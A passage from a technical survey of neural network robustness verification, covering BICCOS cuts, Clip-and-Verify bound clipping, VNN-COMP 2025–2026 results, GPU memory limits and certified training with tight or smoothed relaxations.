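In general, the sum of z over the neurons that the proved case fixed as on, minus the sum over those it fixed as off, is at most one less than the number fixed as on. Unlike an ordinary cutting plane, which removes only points that the network cannot produce, this kind also removes real inputs, but only ones that the verifier has already proved safe.

Unless it is shortened, such a cut is useless in the tree that produced it. If the tree split neuron 1 first and neuron 3 second, every other case already has one of them on and satisfies the inequality. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the cut. It ranks the splits by how much each raised the bound, removes some of the least useful ones and bounds the resulting larger case. If the proof still works with only neuron 3 off, the cut becomes z₃ ≥ 1, which also helps in cases that have not yet split neuron 3. Before the main search,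 BICCOS can also grow several shallow trees with different splits, since a cut from one tree is valid in all the others.

The table gives the number of problems certified in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, out of 30 for oval22 and 200 for each of the others. The last two benchmarks use the larger networks:

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS, tree cuts only | BICCOS, all parts | Upper bound |
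|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 85 | 95 | 94 | 97 | 106 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 95 | 98 | 104 | 109 | 130 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 119 | 125 | 125 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 | 134 | 140 | 140 | 157 |

The best source of cuts changes with network size. The solver's cuts contributed more than the tree's on oval22, the two were about equal on CNN-A-Mix, and the tree's cuts certified more on CNN-B-Adv. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the solver supplied no cuts, and GCP-CROWN did no better than β-CROWN.

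BICCOS needed few cuts to get these results. On CIFAR-100, it used an average of 129 cuts per problem that required branching. The mean number of cases there fell from 1,886 to 1,465. The largest reduction was on CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, from about 63,800 cases with β-CROWN to 18,600 with tree cuts and 9,900 with all parts. On CNN-A-Mix-4, the mean rose from 1,600 to 26,600 with tree cuts. This may be because each mean covers only the problems that the method certified, so a method that certifies harder problems tends to have a higher mean.

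The gains in certified problems are less reliable than they appear in the table. When *Clip-and-Verify* re-ran the same verifiers, β-CROWN's counts barely changed, but BICCOS's fell from 109 to 102 on CNN-B-Adv and from 125 to 121 on CIFAR-100, which cut its lead over β-CROWN on CIFAR-100 from six problems to two.

Zhou and colleagues also include MN-BaB in their comparison, using results from the GCP-CROWN paper. On CNN-A-Mix, MN-BaB certified 35.0% of images with a 600-second limit, while β-CROWN certified 42.5% with a 200-second limit. Joint constraints helped within MN-BaB's own code, but here they did not make up for the other differences between the two programs.

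### Shrinking the cases

A split also narrows the ranges of other neurons, but β-CROWN makes little use of this in practice. Recomputing every neuron's interval after each split would take too much computation in a large network, so the usual implementation computes the intervals once, for the whole input set, and afterwards improves only the bound on the margin. As a result, the triangles deep in the tree are larger than they need to be.

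*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) narrows the intervals with information that bound propagation has already produced. Each split gives a linear inequality in the network's inputs. Take inputs a and b in [−1, 1] and a case that requires a + b ≤ −1. Since neither input can be below −1, neither can be above 0, and the box shrinks to a quarter of its area. Now consider a neuron with input 2a + b + 0.5:

- over the original box, its upper bound is 3.5;
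- over the smaller box, it is 0.5;
- over the smaller box with the inequality a + b ≤ −1, it is −0.5, so the neuron is off throughout the case.

The paper calls the second calculation relaxed clipping and the third complete clipping. Relaxed clipping uses a formula to shrink the box, then evaluates the stored linear bounds over the smaller box. For a network with layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this can take 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for propagating all the bounds again.

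Complete clipping minimises or maximises each selected neuron's linear bound subject to the inequalities. With one inequality, the verifier can find the exact optimum by sorting one ratio per input. With several, it improves one multiplier at a time. One round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, while the solver Gurobi took 2.47 seconds for bounds of similar accuracy. On large networks, the verifier applies complete clipping only to the neurons with the highest branching scores.

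The method combines with β-CROWN and BICCOS, so the paper could measure its contribution directly. These are the problems certified out of 200:

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | β-CROWN with clipping | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 94 | 98 | 102 | 103 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 126 | 121 | 131 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 | 140 | 138 | 144 |

Clipping helped more on the two benchmarks with large networks than on CNN-B-Adv. It also works with activations other than ReLU. On a small vision transformer with about 76,000 parameters, it raised certified accuracy from 59% to 61%, halved the mean time and reduced the number of cases by almost 45%.

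### When a tighter bound pays for itself

The running time of a search is the number of cases multiplied by the time per case. A tighter bound therefore saves time only if it divides the first by more than it multiplies the second. *Clip-and-Verify* gives enough figures to check this on three benchmarks where the verifier splits the input box instead of the neurons. The last two columns follow from the reported totals:

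| Benchmark | Clipping | Cases (millions) | Seconds | Cases divided by | Time per case multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc (neural controllers) | none | 142.3 | 115 | – | – |
| | relaxed | 66.4 | 98 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| | complete | 5.3 | 84 | 27 | 20 |
| acasxu (collision avoidance) | none | 7.2 | 281 | – | – |
| | relaxed | 2.6 | 150 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| | complete | 1.5 | 169 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| nn4sys (computer systems) | none | 4.4 | 1,581 | – | – |
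| | relaxed | 2.3 | 1,166 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| | complete | 2.1 | 2,846 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

On lsnc, complete clipping removed 96% of the cases but cut the running time by only 27%. On nn4sys, it removed half of the cases and almost doubled the running time. Relaxed clipping, which gives looser bounds, was faster on two of the three benchmarks. All versions certified the same number of problems, to within one, so here the tighter bounds affected only the speed.

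On harder problems, clipping can determine whether a proof finishes. For a neural controller of a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, the search without clipping did not finish in three days, while relaxed clipping took 58 hours and complete clipping took 22. When the property covered a larger region, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours.

The time a tighter bound can save grows exponentially with the number of levels of splits it makes unnecessary. In a full tree, removing ten levels makes up for a bound that takes 1,000 times as long to compute, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Tighter bounds are therefore more likely to help on problems that would otherwise need deep trees, which fits Ferrari and colleagues' finding that joint constraints had little effect on easy properties and the most on hard ones. On easy properties, the extra work can make verification slower. BICCOS, for example,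 spends 2 to 10 seconds on its preliminary trees, and β-CROWN may already have finished by then.

Both approaches become harder as networks grow. Each case takes longer to bound, so a verifier can explore fewer levels in the same time. Tight constraints are also harder to obtain, and past a certain network size the integer-programming solver produces none. On the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, the constraints that still helped were by-products of cases and bounds that the verifier had already computed during its search. Even with BICCOS and clipping together, 37 of the 168 CIFAR-100 problems in the upper bound remained undecided.

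## Competition results and memory measurements: which networks verifiers can handle

Developers usually choose the networks, machines and time limits for their own tests, so results from different papers are hard to compare. VNN-COMP, the yearly verification competition, runs all entrants on the same problems and on machines of equal cost. Its 2025 results show that parameter count is a poor predictor of what a verifier can handle. The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided every problem for a network with 138 million parameters, but fewer than two thirds of the problems for networks with about 70,000.

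### How the competition works

An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances whose time limits should add up to at most six hours. Each team picks one of three Amazon cloud machines. One has 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU, and the other two have GPUs with 16 GB and 24 GB of memory.

A proof and a valid counterexample earn the same points. If one tool reports a proof and another a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample to check it. They then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. The regular track contains the benchmarks that at least half of the participants vote for, and an extended track contains the rest.

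Kaulen and colleagues report on seven tools and 25 benchmarks in July 2025. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, covers 13 tools and 30 benchmarks in July 2026. α,β-CROWN won again and decided 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

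### Parameters and inputs

The table lists nine of the 2025 benchmarks by their largest network. The last column gives the share of instances that α,β-CROWN decided, by proof or by counterexample.

| Benchmark | Architecture | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | convolutional | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |
| cGAN | convolutional, transformer | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 100% |
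| TLLVerifyBench | fully connected | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 100% |
| NN4Sys | ReLU and sigmoid | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet | residual | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 87.5% |
| CORA | fully connected | 0.6–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 85% |
| ViT | vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% |
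| ACAS Xu | fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |

VGG16, an image classifier, has almost 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers. Its result is less impressive than it looks, because some of its properties change only a single pixel, while others change all 150,528 input values. The network's first layer applies 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels, so changing one pixel affects at most 9 × 64 = 576 of the layer's 3.2 million outputs, and the rest stay fixed. The affected region widens in later layers, but for these single-pixel properties the set of allowed inputs still has very few dimensions. The benchmark's description gives no radii for the properties that change every pixel, and 18 instances is a small sample.

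The networks in TLLVerifyBench have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, each between −2 and 2. A verifier can split this square of inputs instead of splitting neurons. Halving both sides five times gives 4⁵ = 1,024 small squares, and a GPU can compute output bounds for all of them in parallel. For a CIFAR image, halving the range of every input value once would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes. The parameter count is also inflated by many zero weights, because the benchmark's proposer combined parallel computations into fully connected layers so that more tools could read the networks.

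Even networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but some stable neurons become unstable. In 2025, α,β-CROWN left 49 of 220 instances undecided on a benchmark of such networks and their originals, all of which had at most 625,000 parameters.

### Results on four image benchmarks

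The larger of the two CIFAR-100 networks is almost a standard ResNet-18, with 19 convolutional layers. The smaller one has 17, as does the TinyImageNet network, which distinguishes 200 classes. Every instance in the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT benchmarks had a time limit of 100 seconds. The table gives the 2025 results as proofs + counterexamples. A dash marks a benchmark that the team did not enter.

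| Tool | CIFAR-100 (200) | TinyImageNet (200) | VGG16 (18) | ViT (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 100 + 29 | 137 + 38 | 17 + 1 | 125 + 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 87 + 25, 4 wrong | 116 + 37, 1 wrong | – | 67 + 0 |
| PyRAT | 61 + 25 | 68 + 35 | 13 + 1 | 83 + 0 |
| nnenum | – | – | 14 + 1 | – |
| CORA | 0 + 10 | 0 + 5 | – | – |
| NNV | 190 + 0 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 1 | – |

α,β-CROWN left 71 CIFAR-100 instances, 25 TinyImageNet instances and 75 ViT instances undecided. These figures combine timeouts, crashes and answers of "unknown".

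NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, but α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 of the proofs must be wrong. In one scoring, the organisers accepted both the proof and the counterexample on those instances. In a second scoring, which allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ when checking whether a counterexample violates the property, they penalised NNV for 19 wrong answers. For large networks, NNV can use a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors.

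The SoundnessBench benchmark exposed the same weakness in the scoring. All 50 of its 2025 instances had hidden counterexamples, so any claimed proof was wrong. The first scoring still counted 12 proofs by NeuralSAT and 18 by CORA as correct, and only the second scoring counted them as errors.

Under the stricter 2026 rules, a counterexample must satisfy the input constraints exactly, and the organisers run it in a fixed software environment. If the resulting output falls short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers cannot use that counterexample to penalise another tool's proof. In the long term, Ladner and colleagues want tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

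On CIFAR-100, the 2026 results were clearly better:

| Tool | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 100 + 29 | 127 + 33 |
| Vibecheck | – | 125 + 33 |
| NeuralSAT | 87 + 25 | 104 + 33 |
| Bright | – | 89 + 33 |
| PyRAT | 61 + 25 | 88 + 31 |
| NNV | 190 + 0 | 93 + 12 |

Some of the improvement probably comes from different test images. The organisers list the same version of NeuralSAT's code for both years, yet its proofs rose from 87 to 104, although the listing for 2026 could be out of date. Instances did change in another benchmark, Collins-RUL-CNN, which covers aircraft maintenance. Several tools decided all 62 of its instances in both competitions, but 23 had counterexamples in 2025 and only 17 in 2026. PyRAT also moved from a machine without a GPU to one with a GPU, which explains part of its gain of 27 proofs.

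### Relative scores, filtered instances and time limits

A score of 100 on a benchmark means no other tool did better. In 2025, α,β-CROWN scored 100 on ViT by deciding 62.5% of the instances. On CIFAR-100, its score rose from 67.9 in the first scoring to 100 in the second because NNV's points had changed, although α,β-CROWN's 129 answers were the same in both.

The percentages of decided instances are not certified accuracies either, because α,β-CROWN's developers, who proposed the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT benchmarks, removed the images that plain CROWN could verify. From ViT they also removed the images on which an attack with 1,000 restarts succeeded. They had already dropped two of the four CIFAR-100 networks that the 2022 competition used.

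A benchmark introduced in 2026 shows how much the selection matters. Before choosing the instances, its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six convolutional networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. All six networks had training designed to make certification easier. "Wide" marks the versions with wider layers:

| Dataset and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
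|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide CNN-7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide CNN-7 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide CNN-7 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

α,β-CROWN decided 95% of the 60,000 cases, or 92% if one leaves out the images that the networks misclassify anyway. The benchmark then took ten images per network, and six of these ten had needed more than 100 seconds or had timed out. In the competition, α,β-CROWN decided only 38 of these 60 instances (63%), with an average limit of six minutes.

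In the full test on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the wide network classified more images correctly than the ordinary one, but its certified accuracy was almost six points lower. If every image that timed out were robust, certified accuracy would be 72.6% for the ordinary network and 74.6% for the wide one. The wide network may therefore be just as robust and only harder to verify. At 8/255, verification did not time out more often on the wide network, so width alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify.

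Time limits come mainly from the competition's cap on total time. A CIFAR-100 instance gets 100 seconds because the benchmark has 200 instances and the total may not exceed six hours. Slow problems can also become fast as verifiers improve. In Katz and colleagues' original experiments on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, some instances took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 instances in at most 116 seconds per instance.

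However, more time does not always help. α,β-CROWN spent about 35 days of computing time on the 2,994 cases that timed out in the full test of the six networks, without deciding any of them.

### Bound propagation on GPUs

After both competitions, the organisers concluded that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound. Kaulen and colleagues say the leading tools converged on this design even as the benchmarks became more diverse. The core of the winning tool is β-CROWN, which includes the split conditions from branch and bound in the linear bounds.

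PyRAT is a partial exception. It uses zonotopes and finished third in both years, and in 2025 it did so without a GPU. But it was well behind on the hardest image benchmarks, proving half as many TinyImageNet properties as α,β-CROWN in 2025.

The 2026 competition also included a deliberately simple entrant, SuperSimple. It searches for counterexamples, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and never branches. In the regular track it found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. On CIFAR-100 SuperSimple found 33 counterexamples, as many as the best tools, but no proofs.

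Branching cannot be credited with the whole difference, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU and did not produce results on every benchmark. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report that α-CROWN, running on a GPU, proved one instance for the larger CIFAR-100 network before any branching. Slow hardware may therefore explain some of SuperSimple's missing proofs.

None of the 13 teams in 2026 mentions PRIMA's technique of computing joint hulls for groups of neurons. The closest technique is α,β-CROWN's use of cutting planes. The best results on these benchmarks therefore come from verifiers that use most of their computation on many subproblems with looser bounds. Joint hulls might still be useful at this scale, because no entrant tested them under the competition's rules.

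### Transformers

The ViT benchmark has the smallest networks of the four image benchmarks by parameter count, yet α,β-CROWN decided the smallest share of its instances in 2025. The filtering partly explains this, but transformers also contain operations that are harder to relax than a ReLU.

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch by vectors. Its attention layers combine information from different patches. For each patch i, an attention layer computes a query vector qᵢ, a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. It scores every pair of patches, turns the scores into weights and outputs a weighted sum of the values. Up to a constant factor in the scores, the formulas are

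sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ, pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ), outputᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼvⱼ.

The function that turns scores into weights is called softmax.

Convolutional and fully connected layers multiply neurons by fixed weights, so they cause no relaxation error. In an attention layer, both factors depend on the input, first in qᵢ · kⱼ and then in pᵢⱼvⱼ. Take a product z = xy in which x and y each range over [−1, 1]. Its tightest convex relaxation over this square has four inequalities:

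- z ≥ x + y − 1 and z ≥ −x − y − 1;
- z ≤ x − y + 1 and z ≤ y − x + 1.

At x = y = 0 the true product is 0, but the relaxation allows any value from −1 to 1. In general, the error in each direction at the centre is a quarter of the product of the two ranges' widths. A single split makes a ReLU linear, but a product stays curved however often the verifier splits the ranges of x and y, so splitting reduces the error without eliminating it. α,β-CROWN includes an extension called GenBaB that branches on such functions.

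Softmax introduces exponentials and a division, and each weight depends on all the scores of its patch. For two scores, s₁ and s₂, each in [−1, 1], the first weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. If a verifier bounds the numerator and the denominator separately, it gets [0.37, 2.72] and [0.74, 5.44]. Dividing these intervals gives [0.07, 3.69], although a softmax weight can never exceed 1. The verifier can avoid this loss of precision by rewriting the weight as 1/(1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)), in which s₁ appears only once.

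Normalisation causes a similar problem. Standard transformers use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the current values and divides by their standard deviation. Both quantities change with the input, so the verifier has to relax squares, a square root and another division. Batch normalisation uses fixed averages from training when the network is in use, so it is an affine map, which the verifier can handle exactly.

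The developers of the ViT benchmark avoided layer normalisation altogether. Considering the difficulty of verifying transformers, they replaced it with batch normalisation and made the networks shallow and narrow:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads per layer | 3 | 3 |
| Patch size in pixels | 16 × 16 | 8 × 8 |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 59.8% | 62.2% |
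| Radius to verify | 1/255 | 1/255 |

The first network splits a 32 × 32-pixel CIFAR image into only four patches, and the second into 16. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 75 of the 200 instances undecided. An extensive attack had found no adversarial examples for these images, but some may still exist.

In 2025, ViT was in the extended track and only three tools had results on it. In 2026, it moved into the regular track after enough participants voted for it, which suggests that more tools can now read transformers.

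The competition includes larger transformers only where the input has very few dimensions. The cGAN networks, some of which contain vision transformers, have up to 68 million parameters. They generate a road image from a distance and four noise values, then estimate the distance from the image. A verifier therefore has just five inputs to vary. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each decided 20 of 21 such instances.

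The text benchmark safeNLP uses a transformer, Sentence-BERT, to convert sentences into vectors, but the verifier checks only a small classifier with about 4,000 parameters, on boxes in a 30-dimensional space. α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 instances in 2025. Each proof covers only the vectors in the given box, so a rephrased sentence has no guarantee if Sentence-BERT maps it to a point outside the box.

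In 2026, Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen, who also develop NeuralSAT, proposed ZonoGPT, an abstract domain for large GPT models. None of the networks that Ladner and colleagues describe is a large GPT model.

### What has to fit on a GPU

A verifier's memory use depends on much more than the size of the network. During bound propagation, the GPU holds the network's weights and the coefficients of the linear expressions that the verifier is substituting. α-CROWN also needs a slope for each unstable neuron. The GPU stores the weights once but may need separate coefficients and slopes for each margin and each subproblem in a batch.

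Weights alone would rarely fill a GPU's memory. VGG16's 138 million parameters take up 552 MB at four bytes each, and a 24 GB GPU could hold six billion.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin therefore had to build an unusually wide network to test a large weight matrix. It has 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 ReLUs, so the matrix has

262,144 × 4,096 = 2¹⁸ × 2¹² = 2³⁰ entries.

At four bytes each, the weights take up 2³² bytes, or about 4.3 GB. The batch used more memory. For 2,048 inputs, each quantity that the verifier stores per hidden neuron takes up 2¹¹ × 2¹⁸ × 4 bytes, or about 2.1 GB. The peak of 26.8 GB corresponds to the weights plus ten or eleven such arrays. A smaller batch would have fitted on the competition's 24 GB GPU, but the verifier would have needed more passes.

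Deeper networks need more memory because CROWN also has to bound the intermediate neurons. To express n neurons in terms of m earlier ones, it needs n × m coefficients for the lower bounds and as many for the upper bounds. For two layers of 65,536 neurons, one matrix of these coefficients takes about 17 GB. For the first two layers of VGG16, which have 3.2 million neurons each, it would take 41 TB.

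Verifiers avoid storing such matrices in full. They can process a few neurons at a time, skip those that are already stable, and use the fact that a convolution connects each neuron to only a few others. Memory use also depends on the property being verified, as precision does. If only one pixel changes, at most 576 neurons in VGG16's first layer can change with it.

Running bound propagation on a GPU had made it practical to verify networks with over 100,000 neurons by 2021. GPUPoly took about two seconds per image on the driving network in the PRIMA experiments. It computes one set of bounds per image, without tuning slopes or splitting the problem, so it needs much less memory than a verifier that processes thousands of subproblems at once.

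### Dividing the work between two GPUs

If one GPU has too little memory, a verifier can spread the data over several. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques from large-model training to the software behind α,β-CROWN and tested them on two NVIDIA A40 GPUs with 48 GB each.

Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix and the matching coefficients between the GPUs. Each GPU works on half of the hidden neurons, and the GPUs then add up their results. On the network with 262,144 ReLUs, this reduced peak memory per GPU from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB.

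In deeper networks, the method achieves this saving by using intervals for some inner neurons, which produces the looser bounds described earlier. Computing exact linear bounds for those neurons would require the GPUs to exchange data at every step. In a network with one hidden layer, the bounds are no looser, because interval arithmetic is exact for a first layer whose inputs range over a box.

The other technique, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the stored weights. Before the verifier processes a layer, the GPUs assemble its complete weight matrix, and they delete it again afterwards. The arithmetic does not change, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. The table gives peak memory in MB for fully connected networks with CROWN:

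| Width | Layers | One GPU | Two GPUs, each | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4 | 3,800 | 2,527 | 34% |
| 8,192 | 4 | 14,759 | 9,782 | 34% |
| 4,096 | 8 | 16,726 | 10,232 | 39% |

For networks up to 1,024 neurons wide, the saving was negligible.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a simple model of what to expect. Take d layers of width h, P GPUs, and C coefficient matrices in memory at the same time. In units of h² numbers, the peak is

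- d + C on one GPU;
- (d + C)/P with tensor parallelism;
- d/P + 1 + C with sharded weights.

Adding GPUs shrinks only the d/P term in the last formula, because each GPU must still hold a complete weight matrix and all the coefficients.

For four layers and two GPUs, the model predicts savings of 12% to 21%, well below the measured 34%. Most of the measured saving cannot come from dividing the weights, because the four matrices of the narrower network take up at most 270 MB in total and peak memory fell by 1,273 MB. The paper attributes the excess to other overheads on the single GPU, which the sharded version partly avoids. A more memory-efficient program for one GPU might achieve much of the same saving.

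### Memory during branching

Dividing the weights hardly helps once the verifier starts to branch. For the MNIST network labelled as having six layers of 256 neurons, the weights take up 1.5 MB. With 4,096 subproblems in a batch, the tunable slopes take up about 1.5 GB, a thousand times as much. The table compares peak memory in MB for identical work:

| Network | Subproblems per batch | One GPU | Two GPUs, each |
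|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 256 | 512 | 212 | 216 |
| MNIST, 6 × 256 | 4,096 | 1,537 | 1,541 |
| CIFAR-100, smaller ResNet | 64 | 960 | 930 |
| CIFAR-100, larger ResNet | 64 | 4,611 | 4,642 |

In three of the four cases, sharding slightly increased the peak, because exchanging the weights also needs some memory. The larger ResNet has less than 100 MB of weights but more than 4 GB of slopes. Even the small vision transformer from the competition peaked at 1,020 MB, with only 0.3 MB of weights.

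The array of slopes has one entry for each combination of neuron, margin and subproblem. CIFAR-100 has 99 wrong classes, so each image has up to 99 margins. For example, a network with 100,000 unstable neurons would need 100,000 × 99 × 4 bytes, or about 40 MB, for each subproblem, and a batch of 64 subproblems would need about 2.5 GB. A verifier could reduce this by treating a few margins at a time, which takes more passes, or by sharing slopes between margins, which gives looser bounds.

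Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that dividing the slopes between GPUs is the most important next step. Until then, a verifier can reduce the batch size. On the MNIST network, each additional subproblem took up about 0.37 MB, so a 24 GB GPU could hold roughly 65,000 of them. At 40 MB per subproblem, as in the illustration, it could hold about 600. Memory therefore limits how many subproblems a verifier can bound in parallel, which slows the search on large networks long before the weights stop fitting on the GPU.

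## Experiments that change the network or the guarantee

Tighter relaxations, faster branching and more GPU memory all help verify a network that is already trained. Researchers can also train the network to be easier to verify, or accept a weaker guarantee. Training makes the larger difference for the verifiers discussed so far. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, they can certify about two thirds of the test images for a seven-layer network with about 17 million parameters that was trained to be easier to verify, but almost none for an adversarially trained network of the same design.

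### Training on relaxed bounds

A common training loss for an input of class t is

log(1 + Σ exp(−m_i)),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes and m_i is the margin over class i. Robust training should minimise the highest value of this loss over all allowed inputs, which is too hard to compute. Adversarial training uses the loss at the worst input that an attack finds, which is a lower bound on the maximum. Certified training replaces each margin by a verifier's lower bound on it, which gives an upper bound on the maximum.

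Suppose there are two classes, the smallest margin an attack finds is 2, and the relaxation only guarantees a margin of at least −1. The adversarial loss is log(1 + e⁻²) = 0.13, while the certified loss is log(1 + e) = 1.31. The network may already be robust on this input, but certified training keeps adjusting the weights to raise the bound. The bound can rise because the true margin grows or the relaxation tightens, for example when unstable neurons become stable. This is why DeepPoly alone could certify almost every robust image on PRIMA's provably trained ResNet.

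### Why looser bounds often train better networks

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, found that tighter relaxations are usually not better for training, even though they overstate the loss by less. They trained small networks with five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. The table gives the certified percentages for convolutional networks, at ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Tightness is the area under the curve of certified share against radius, measured on an ordinarily trained MNIST network.

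| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8 | 29.0 | yes | yes |
| hBox (intervals only at unstable ReLUs) | 1.76 | 83.7 | 20.0 | no | yes |
| CROWN with interval bounds for inner neurons | 2.15 | 75.4 | 24.3 | no | no |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 | 22.8 | yes | no |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | out of memory | no | no |

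Intervals gave the best result in five of the six combinations of dataset and network tested. Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, the best possible weights for the tighter one certify at least as many inputs. hBox is strictly tighter than intervals, yet training with it gave worse networks, so the weakness must lie in the search for good weights.

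They attribute this to two properties of the loss. The first is discontinuity, which appears even in a network with one weight w that computes max(x + w, 0) + 1 for x in [−1, 1]. For w between −1 and 1, the ReLU is unstable and the true minimum is 1. CROWN chooses the lower line y ≥ 0 when w ≤ 0, which gives the exact bound of 1. When w > 0, it switches to y ≥ v, and the bound becomes w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to almost 0 as w rises above zero. At w = 0.01, the gradient points toward larger w, which raises the bound only slightly, although decreasing w by 0.01 would raise it to 1. Intervals give the exact bound of 1 for all w between −1 and 1.

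The second property, sensitivity, is how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. With intervals, the output bounds change piecewise linearly as the first layer's weights move along a straight line. DeepZ and CROWN use the slope u/(u − l), so the weights also enter through a division at every ReLU layer. The output bound is then a ratio of polynomials, whose degree is at most 60,000 for two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

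The best evidence for the first explanation comes from an experiment in which Jovanović and colleagues deliberately widened the interval bounds. One version widened every interval by the same amount on each side, which kept the bounds continuous. Another widened them by varying amounts, never more than the first. Its bounds were tighter, but they jumped as the weights changed. At one setting, the continuous version certified 80.0% of MNIST images, while the tighter version certified 57.0% with the most jumps and 81.8% with only a few. Both tightness and continuity therefore matter, and which matters more depends on the number of jumps.

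The two properties do not explain every result in the table. CROWN with interval bounds has both defects, yet on CIFAR-10 it beat hBox and DeepZ, which each have only one. Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the existing relaxations, but fixing one property often made another worse, and none of the repaired versions trained better networks than intervals did.

### Smoothing the loss

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, changed the loss and left the relaxation alone. They replace the loss at the current weights θ by its average over random changes to the weights:

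L_σ(θ) = E[L(θ + z)], where z is normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

This average is provably continuous and differentiable even if L has jumps. In the example with one weight, the smoothed bound falls gradually as w passes zero, so its gradient points towards the better side. If σ is too small, the local optima remain, and if it is too large, the loss becomes too flat to give a direction.

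The average has to be estimated from samples. One method, PGPE, compares the loss at pairs of opposite weight changes and needs no gradients, but some of its training runs took over a week on eight GPUs. The other, RGS, averages ordinary gradients at two randomly shifted copies of the weights and is up to 40 times faster. Its justification is weaker, because gradients carry no information about jumps in the loss, and averaging over more copies doesn't change that.

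The table gives certified accuracy in per cent. Balauca and colleagues used PGPE for the MNIST networks and RGS for the rest, and certified all of them with MN-BaB, the branch-and-bound verifier with joint constraints. The last column gives results for MTL-IBP, a widely used method that mixes the adversarial and interval losses.

| Dataset and ε | Parameters | Intervals | DeepPoly | DeepPoly, smoothed | MTL-IBP |
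|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 5,200 | 91.2 | 90.0 | 91.5 | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 5,200 | 77.2 | 66.7 | 74.3 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 281,000 | 45.4 | 53.2 | 54.9 | 53.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 1.25 million | – | – | 59.3 | 56.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 281,000 | 29.1 | – | 25.3 | 29.6 |

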